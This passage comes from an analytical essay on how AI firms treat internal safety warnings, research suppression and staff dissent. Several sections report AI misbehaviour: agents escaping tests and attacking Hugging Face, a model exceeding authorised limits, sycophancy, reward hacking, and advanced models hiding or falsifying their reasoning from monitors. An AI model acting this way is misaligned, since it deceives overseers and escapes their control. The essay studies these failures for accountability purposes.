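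Outside researchers describe a similar reception. In July 2026 the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared chat that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Pusateri said OpenAI took immediate action on flaws that outside researchers reported. Hacktron's experience gives some independent support to the staff's account of how OpenAI received bad news about security, although the researchers were not employees and nobody overruled them.

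### Launches and trials

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 with users in India as part of a new version of the Bing search engine. The safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI had jointly set up to review such releases had not yet approved the model. Warren and Trahan, in *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman*, recall that Microsoft first denied the test, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. That reversal makes this one of the better-supported cases. It is not strictly an override, however, because the test went ahead before the board had reached a decision.

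The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google reviewers had recommended against the imminent launch of Bard, the company's first rival to ChatGPT. People familiar with the process said that the reviewers' director removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks they had missed. Google launched Bard that spring as a limited experiment. If the sources are right, this was closer to suppression than to an override, because whoever approved the launch would have read a milder document than the reviewers wrote.

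In May 2024, OpenAI's staff objected to the company's plan to release GPT-4o that month. According to a Washington Post investigation, leaders went ahead and rushed the safety tests, despite having promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test new models thoroughly. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, but accepted that its teams had found the launch stressful (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). The two sides could both be sincere, since a company can run every test on its list and still leave its testers too little time to follow up an odd result. Five senators wrote to OpenAI about the matter (Whistleblower Network News, *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*), and the Post's report added to pressure over the company's restrictive contracts with its staff.

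OpenAI admitted to a clearer mistake the next year. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, so that it flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company explained afterwards that its usual tests had looked good and that users in a trial had liked the new version. Some of its expert testers, though, had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, began to withdraw it three days later, and afterwards called the decision to release it "the wrong call".

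The testers were in much the same position as Roger Boisjoly on the eve of the Challenger launch. OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, so they had only an impression to set against favourable numbers. The company promised to give such impressions more weight and to let them block a launch. The evidence for this warning is unusually good because it comes from the company that made the decision, which had no obvious interest in inventing it. The override was mild, however. The testers had not reported a danger, and decision-makers who trusted a large user trial over a few people's unease were following a method that often works.

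### The Tumbler Ridge account

Some internal warnings concern users rather than models. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence. Employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders banned the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported the internal debate later that month.

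OpenAI said the account's activity had not met its standard for referral to the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It contacted the police after the attack. It also loosened its criteria and told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account under the new ones.

The outcome makes the leaders' decision look worse than it may have been. Very few people who write violent things to a chatbot go on to kill anyone, and a company that reported all of them would send the police to many harmless people's homes, so a high threshold for reporting was defensible. But the employees had read the conversations and thought they warranted calling the police, and a threshold meant to filter out false alarms from software need not be as strict once people have reviewed the evidence. The employees' messages to their leaders, and the leaders' replies,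 would largely show whether the decision was reasonable.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

The latest warnings concern decisions executives have yet to make. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 24 November, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some think the problems are fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

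The researchers' worry has a technical basis. In reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at cheating to earn them. Developers have tried to catch this by reading the model's written reasoning. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it. If so, monitors like the ones missing from OpenAI's July tests would become less reliable just as the companies came to depend on them more.

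OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. It added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face attack supports that point, since OpenAI had never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

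Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, enough to establish that the fear is widespread among people close to the work, but not that executives have overruled anyone. Mills describes an open debate, and some of the most senior people at both companies have voiced similar worries in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote in September that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". If the companies release these models, the reporting will help show what the executives had heard beforehand.

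### When caution won

Executives have also acted on internal warnings. On 28 September 2026, the day before the Times described the e-mails, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest flagship model, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and its competitors were still releasing theirs.

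OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. After the September escape, it stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days. It also set up a process for employees to report misaligned model behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour*.

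The Hugging Face attack could explain much of this, because by September members of Congress and state attorneys general were asking questions and another incident would have been very damaging. One case is harder to explain that way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an unreleased model built for long tasks, which staff had been using, began to fail in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI cut off access, designed new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then let some staff use the model again. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so it must have decided to cut off access before it knew what those agents had done.

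An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that the pause boded well for safety, because OpenAI had taken down "a well loved system" even though this slowed the company down. Zvi quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* and replies, "The bad news is that OpenAI doing this was good news." His point is fair, but the episode is still evidence against the idea that OpenAI's leaders always put speed first. In roughly the same few months, the company withdrew a popular internal tool because of what it had observed, but also left a set of hacking tests unmonitored.

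### Which cases become public

These cases don't show how often executives override warnings, because the public mostly hears about an override when something goes wrong afterwards. If the agents had stayed inside their test environment in July, the two employees' e-mails would probably still be private, and the executives who sent the reply might remember it as an ordinary scheduling decision. Warnings that executives heed are even less visible, because nobody has a reason to call a reporter when a launch slips by three weeks so the team can fix a flaw.

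To see how misleading this can be, suppose a company's staff give 100 serious warnings and its executives heed 70.

| What happened to the warning | Number of cases | Cases the public hears about |
|---|---|---|
| Executives heeded it | 70 | 2 |
| Executives overrode it, and no visible harm followed | 27 | 3 |
| Executives overrode it, and visible harm followed | 3 | 3 |

A reader of the news would know of eight warnings. Executives overrode six, and three of those overrides ended badly. Of the warnings raised inside the company, executives overrode only 30%, and only one override in ten led to visible harm.

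Publicly known cases can also understate how often executives override warnings. Suppose the executives had overridden 70 warnings and heeded 30, but the staff were more afraid of talking to the press. The public might still hear of the same eight cases, and newspaper readers couldn't tell the two companies apart. Some harms also take years to appear or are never traced to the decision that allowed them, so a lack of visible harm doesn't always mean the executives were right.

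Heeded warnings are underreported, though companies can partly correct for this by publicising them. OpenAI, for example, announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and described its pauses. But it chooses which cases to disclose, and outsiders can't easily check its accounts. And if a model is never released, no one finds out whether the researchers who objected to it were right.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Most of the cases here come from OpenAI, which has the largest known number of incidents involving its models and many former employees willing to talk. OpenAI may have made worse decisions, but it may also have drawn more reporters, or staff elsewhere may have kept quieter. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic of the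 company, told the Times that this was in some sense an OpenAI-specific problem because the company's security was very bad, but that the other companies were not much better.

Hindsight adds a further bias because it draws attention to the warning that came true over the others that staff sent that spring. If OpenAI's employees sent executives 50 complaints about 50 different dangers, one of them was quite likely to look prophetic by the end of the summer. This objection does little to weaken the case based on the e-mails about monitoring, since the request was specific and would have required little, and the reply did not address it. The decisions on the 2023 hack and the Tumbler Ridge account are harder to condemn, because in each case the leaders had a reason that was relevant to the staff's concern.

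## How can negative analysis be limited without an open ban?

Managers can prevent unwelcome findings without ordering anyone to keep quiet, by controlling what staff study, what they may write down and how much computing power they get. This is usually harder to prove than an override, because managers also control these things for ordinary reasons and a researcher whose study never began may have nothing to show. The two employees who e-mailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring, by contrast, could show reporters the exchange.

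### Reviewing papers before publication

In 2020, Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its existing checks of researchers' papers for trade secrets and similar problems. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying topics such as face analysis or categorizing people by race or gender, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). A fuller version of the story, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), lists more topics, including the oil industry, China, religion, self-driving vehicles and any study of Google's services for bias.

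In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about software that recommends content to users. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. Messages quoted by VOA Learning English show that the authors then made changes "to remove all references to Google products."

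The evidence that this review existed is strong, because Reuters saw internal messages and spoke to eight current and former employees about it, and Google declined to comment. It is less clear how much the review distorted the research. An author can soften a paper's tone without changing its results. Removing the product names is more serious, because readers would learn how recommendation software can go wrong but not whether the researchers had seen this happen at Google.

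TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* notes that Google was already facing criticism over Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team. Gebru and several colleagues had written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from training text. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. Jeff Dean, who ran the company's AI research, told employees that the paper ignored relevant studies and that the authors had submitted it a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her.

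Outsiders could test both of Dean's complaints if they had Google's records. If missing citations were the problem, the reviewers could have sent the authors a list and asked for a revision, as a journal would. If lateness was the problem, the records should show that Google also rejected late papers that praised its products. An academic conference later accepted the paper after peer review, so the work probably met professional standards. But the conference's reviewers had no reason to care whether the paper's description of Google's systems was outdated, and a company can fairly object to an outdated one.

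Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had tightened its own publication rules by 2025. Seven current and former scientists there described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considers "strategic" now wait six months before publication. Researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserves publication, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

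Commercial secrecy probably explains most of this. Rivals have made a great deal of money from the transformer papers, the Google research on which today's language models rest, and one researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing them now. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for another claim, in Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed worse. But DeepMind reportedly also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which it would have had reason to publish if it only wanted to look good. Wanting to avoid public quarrels over whose model is worse would explain both.

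Counting a laboratory's papers doesn't reveal much, because reassigning researchers reduces the number of papers on a subject even if the publication rules stay the same. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the Financial Times found in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within a year. Those papers described its prizewinning work on proteins. Outsiders can more easily notice a missing document if the company has promised it. Google had pledged to report publicly on its models' risks, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its counterpart to a system card. It published a simplified six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google had called the release a preview, which may explain the delay, but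 people could already use the model.

Review records would help most in showing whether a company blocks papers to protect trade secrets or to suppress criticism. If reviewers blocked 5% of papers favourable to the company's products and 40% of equally rigorous papers critical of them, trade secrets would be a poor explanation for the difference. They would still be a possible one, because a paper on how to break a model's safeguards reveals more than a paper on its test scores.

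### Steering research towards advocacy

A company can limit negative analysis without rejecting any papers if researchers already know which subjects are welcome. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become hard to publish high-quality research there, according to four anonymous people cited in WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said that his parting message to colleagues described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for the company, and that at least one other member of the team had left for similar reasons. Cunningham declined to comment.

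Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that WIRED obtained. He argued that OpenAI should act as a responsible leader in AI and, as Futurism's *Closed Book* also reports, that it should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. This is a reasonable view of a company's duty to the public, but it doesn't answer Cunningham's complaint. OpenAI can pay for retraining schemes and still let its economists publish an estimate of how many people will need them, and that estimate would probably improve the schemes.

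The evidence here is weaker than in Google's case. The memo confirms that there was a dispute and that a senior executive took it seriously. But the complaint is about a gradual shift in emphasis, which no single rejected paper could prove, and the four people who described it may have shared Cunningham's frustrations. OpenAI's economists also have an innocent reason to write more about benefits than harms. Their best data are records of how people use ChatGPT, which can show that a lawyer drafted a contract in ten minutes but not that the firm then didn't hire a junior lawyer.

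The team's forerunner was part of AGI Readiness, a group that studied how well OpenAI and the world were prepared for highly capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI broke up the group in October 2024, the economists moved to the company's new chief economist. The move may have given them better data and a wider audience, but it may also have put them closer to people who had to defend the company's policies.

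Outsiders can't see which studies the team left unfinished. OpenAI could make this visible by publicly registering each research question before its economists look at the data, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. If most of the questions about job losses never led to a paper while most of those about productivity did, the company would have to explain the difference. Some studies fail because the data are poor, so OpenAI would also need to publish a short reason for each study it dropped.

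### Lawyers who decide what researchers may ask

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers alleged that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive safety research since 2021 (AFP, *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies*, 2025). In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Two of the six researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, had studied the safety of Meta's virtual-reality headsets and testified about it under oath (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Hidden Harms*, 2026).

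Sattizahn said that lawyers intervened at every stage of a study, limiting the topics, questions and methods before he collected any data. They might watch the data collection and tell researchers to erase anything the lawyers thought too sensitive. Once he had written a report, they went through it with him and told him which slides and lines to remove. Meta's researchers had to delete the underlying data within 90 days to protect participants' privacy, so removing a slide could erase the only remaining record of a finding. Savage said that lawyers told her not to investigate the kinds of harm children were suffering in virtual reality.

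Sattizahn said the lawyers told him dozens of times that some data were too risky to hold, because an outside audit would reveal that Meta had known about the harms. If he is right, Meta acted out of fear of legal exposure, which can make a company prefer not to test. He also said that lawyers required outside contractors to collect the data so that Meta could have sensitive material erased.

The most serious allegation concerns an interview in Germany, where Meta had resumed headset sales in 2022. A boy told the researchers that strangers in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his younger brother, about eight or nine, and asked him for nude photographs. Sattizahn says Meta tried to stop the questioning while the boys' mother was asking her son to go on, then told the team to delete its notes and recordings.

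A lawyer could have had a legitimate reason to order the deletion. Privacy law restricts what a company may record about young children without a parent's consent, and a brother's account of a sexual approach is highly sensitive personal data. Sattizahn says the mother gave explicit consent. A signed consent form and the lawyers' written reason for the deletion would largely settle whether it was justified. Even if Meta had to delete the recordings, it could have kept an anonymous note that a family had reported the incident.

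Savage said Meta cancelled a study she had proposed on how to identify users' true ages, after its chief technology officer had approved it with more than $1 million in funding. The company gave no explanation, which she called very unusual there. She believes better data on ages would have forced Meta to close many children's accounts. That is a plausible motive, but she is inferring it, and companies cancel million-dollar projects for many reasons.

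Meta denied the allegations and called the hearing's central claims "nonsense", according to MyJoyOnline. Its spokeswoman Dani Lever said the researchers had picked examples to fit "a predetermined and false narrative", and that Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues related to its virtual-reality division, including young people's safety (TechYes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*). Sattizahn told the senators the number was meaningless because lawyers had pruned the research it counted.

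He is largely right, because 180 approvals are consistent with either account. It would be more useful to know how many proposals the lawyers rejected or rewrote, and which questions they struck out. But Meta did let some damaging research go ahead. Sattizahn's own survey in January 2023 found that nearly half of its headset users had experienced harm, and one in ten severe harm. He says lawyers later refused to let the survey run again unless he dropped the questions about emotional and psychological harm.

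This is the best-supported case of suppression here, because several people tell a similar story, two of them under oath, and they gave Congress documents. However, Meta's lawyers didn't testify at the hearing, and the senators openly sided with the witnesses. Sattizahn has first-hand knowledge but also a grievance, since Meta dismissed him in 2024. He told the senators that he had not heard of such deference to lawyers at any other technology company, so it would be rash to assume other frontier developers work the same way.

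A report's drafts would show whether lawyers had corrected its wording or removed its findings. Senator Ashley Moody said that Meta had advised researchers to avoid words such as "illegal" and "non-compliant", and the witnesses agreed. Taken alone, that advice is defensible, since a psychologist is not qualified to decide what is illegal. But a lawyer who deletes the share of children who reported harassment is removing a finding. Courts and regulators can sometimes obtain drafts, although Meta's researchers say they were also told to involve lawyers in their work so that attorney-client privilege would keep it confidential. Other outsiders see only the final version. They are not much better informed when a company sets the scope of an outside inquiry, as OpenAI did when it asked METR to analyse one week of the Hugging Face attack.

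### Withholding resources and dissolving teams

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its superalignment team, which was to work out how to control a future AI system smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to this, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

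The promise was vague, so this may not have been a clear breach. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. A team that received 4% in its first year would have been far short on the first reading, slightly short on the second and ahead of schedule on the third. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, so nobody could check whether the large final instalment would arrive.

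Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account and said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. A sixth disagreed, saying the team had been short of computing power from the start. If the sixth source is right, the shortage is less likely to have been a punishment for Sutskever's vote, but there is more reason to doubt that the original promise was sincere.

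Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. This was a real disagreement about research, and they may have been right, because nobody knew whether methods designed for a hypothetical superintelligence would work. But it doesn't explain why they promised the computing power or why they didn't announce that they had changed their minds.

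Computing power is scarce at every AI company, and OpenAI presumably refused some of its product teams' requests too. The most useful evidence would therefore be each team's refusal rate. If OpenAI refused 80% of the superalignment team's requests and 75% of everyone else's, scarcity explains the refusals. If the rate for everyone else was only 20%, executives had decided that the superalignment team's work mattered less. Even then, they might have thought its research unpromising rather than feared what it would find. A message linking the refusals to an expected result would be much stronger evidence of suppression.

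When OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team, it reassigned about 25 people to other parts of the company. It did much the same with the AGI Readiness team that October. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had broken up a third team and moved its seven members elsewhere. That team was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that by August both Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had left OpenAI.

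A reorganisation can help safety work. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* considers this possibility after OpenAI moved the superalignment researchers into its broader research arm, but grants that critics had good reason to be sceptical. A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model can find a fault while it is still easy to fix. But she also loses a manager whose job is to argue for her work. Sutskever had left by the time of the reorganisation, and Kahn's sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win computing power for it.

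Whether disbanding a team limits negative analysis depends on whether its work continues under another name. Rosie Campbell, a former member of AGI Readiness, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she left after the company had disbanded two safety teams (Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*). OpenAI let members of the teams look for other jobs inside the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, according to Piedmont Exedra. One person's job search isn't enough to show whether the work continued. A company could show this by publishing how many staff and how much computing power each line of safety research had a year before and a year after a reorganisation. Outsiders can only make a rough estimate by tracking who publishes what and where former team members go, and they will miss any work the company keeps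 internal.

### Replacing human reviewers

Human reviewers at Meta used to assess whether new features for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread false information before the company launched them. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (May 2025) described internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. An automated system would approve most changes, including important updates to the company's algorithms. Fortune (2025) reported that the plan also covered sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

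Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle complex cases and that products in the European Union would go through a separate process (The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*). Both the documents and the reply can be accurate, since most changes to a large app are probably harmless. Automation could also spare reviewers from reading hundreds of trivial proposals, which may leave them tired by the time a dangerous one arrives, and software applies the same rule every time. The evidence that Meta had this plan is strong, but nothing in these reports shows that Meta adopted it to avoid bad news.

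The danger is that the system judges whether a change is low-risk from a questionnaire filled out by the product team, which wants to launch. Zvika Krieger, a former Meta director of responsible innovation, warned in the same reporting that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

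Suppose product teams propose 1,000 changes, of which 40 could do serious harm. Based on the teams' answers, the system sends 100 changes to human reviewers, including 30 of those 40, and approves the other 900 itself. Nobody examines the remaining 10 harmful changes, yet Meta could truthfully say that people review the complex cases and that almost 99% of the automatic approvals were sound.

Automation also removes a potential dissenter. A human reviewer who thinks a feature will hurt children can refuse to sign, write to a director or, as Savage did, testify to the Senate. If software approves the same feature, the company has a record of a risk assessment and no reviewer who disagreed with it. This would be true even if the software were more accurate than the reviewer, so a company that automates its reviews for good reasons still needs another way for people to raise objections.

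To find out whether the system works, people have to review a random sample of the changes it approved, without being told its decision. The sample has to be fairly large. If 10 of the 900 approved changes are harmful, a sample of 100 has about a 31% chance of containing none of them, while a sample of 300 has less than a 2% chance. Outsiders can't run this check, but they can look for features that Meta launched in the United States and altered or withheld in Europe, where the separate process applies. European law is stricter, so a difference would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove that the American review had failed.

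A company that wanted to run such checks would keep some experienced reviewers. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for products, explained that technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number of jobs cut at more than 100. Meta hasn't said how many of those employees had reviewed the kinds of change that the software now approves.

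## What do safety staff do when they are overruled, and what does it cost them?

An analyst who has lost an argument with executives can keep arguing, leave, or stay and keep quiet. The economist Albert Hirschman called the first two responses voice and exit in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. By loyalty he meant an attachment that makes people put off leaving, and he thought it often made them complain more. Researchers who later applied his terms to employees used the word more narrowly, for people who stay and wait in silence.

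Hirschman was most interested in how the responses affect one another. Managers take a complaint more seriously when the person making it might leave, but a critic who leaves can no longer object from inside the organization.

### Taking the case to the board

Unlike most dissenters, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sat on the company's board and could vote to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023, he and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, removed Altman. They told the public little more than that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

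Sutskever described the preparations under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and setting executives against one another. He sent it in a self-deleting form because he feared a leak. He didn't show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the complaints disappear. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. He called the board's process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

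The directors had to reverse Altman's dismissal within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. He, Toner and McCauley gave up their board seats. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They also had little reason to trust directors who wouldn't explain their decision.

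The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's dismissal was a revolt over safety, as people often describe it. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Toner said two months later that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, responded by citing the review.

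In her book *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Altman told Murati that, according to OpenAI's lawyers, the new model GPT-4 Turbo didn't need approval from the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who didn't know where Altman had got that impression. If Altman misled her deliberately, he was trying to prevent a risk review, which is suppression. But he may have misunderstood the lawyers.

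The board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but that authority gave it little power once nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The directors might have kept more support if they had checked and published one specific example.

### Two open letters

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, one of whom had previously been at Anthropic. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves, and whistleblower law mostly covered illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

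- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away pay that an employee has already earned.
- It will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let staff criticise its technology openly, provided that they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

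The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides whether the other routes have failed and could be wrong. The signatories limited it by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel, once one existed.

OpenAI had dropped its restrictions on criticism by former staff 12 days before the letter, and the company pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline. Legal protection has come more slowly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) still described federal protections written for AI employees as proposals in August 2026.

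The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330 and Google 191. According to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

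The 2026 letter was hardly dissent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Anthropic's endorsement. The letter addressed its request to the government, so an executive could sign without changing anything at his own company. Staff also seem to have found it safer to sign than the 2024 letter. Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names in 2024, compared with 267 of 1,134, or just under a quarter, in 2026. The letter could still help an overruled analyst, since an executive who has asked for a way to slow AI down will find it awkward to call her alarmist for wanting to delay one model.

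### Organising across companies

After the Hugging Face attack, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do. Some researchers formed groups, including the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the coalition in September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. She encouraged people staying in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage.

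The best researchers have a great deal of leverage over their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies competing for them have offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

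OpenAI disputes part of this. A spokesperson told Curi that the company ultimately bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources also said executives were adapting to a political backlash and to the year's safety incidents, so they might have changed position without any pressure from staff. The cancelled donation is somewhat better evidence of staff influence, because the researchers had objected to that particular group, but Brockman could have had other reasons.

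These successes concern politics, and in none of them did an executive reverse a launch because staff organised. Not everyone who analyses risk has a star researcher's leverage, either. A company may fall behind its rivals if it loses the scientist who designs its training runs, whereas losing an analyst who wanted to delay a model may let it release the model sooner.

Collective action could help with that problem, because researchers who are hard to replace can use their bargaining power on the analysts' behalf. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues for doing this through the National Labor Relations Act, which protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without an official union. Staff could demand outside auditors or a minimum number of safety researchers, and present these demands as workplace issues.

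Companies fear that agreeing to slow down together would break antitrust law, and the essay also suggests a way around this problem. Suppose Altman tells his researchers to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because otherwise Anthropic will build it first. OpenAI's staff could refuse and ask Anthropic's staff to refuse the same project. Neither company would then gain by building the model, although Meta or a Chinese developer could still gain by doing so.

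The law may not extend that far. The Act excludes supervisors, which could include many senior researchers, and gives weaker protection to strikes over matters remote from working conditions. According to the essay itself, a deal between two groups of staff might be on the edge of legality, particularly if their chief executives had tacitly arranged it. Its argument relies less on the law than on how hard it would be for a company to replace a dozen of its best researchers if it dismissed them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that October suggests that smaller groups are less secure.

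Employees also need to know about a decision before they can object to it. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes how Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have made it very hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run. After the draft leaked and drew heavy criticism, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite part of it. Wiblin wants staff to keep up the pressure and thinks such pressure has worked remarkably well for the effort involved. His assessment may be too favorable, since he is an advocate and people tend to remember the campaigns that worked.

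### Public resignations

Researchers who resign over safety often object to where the company or the industry is heading, which is different from alleging that an executive overrode an analysis.

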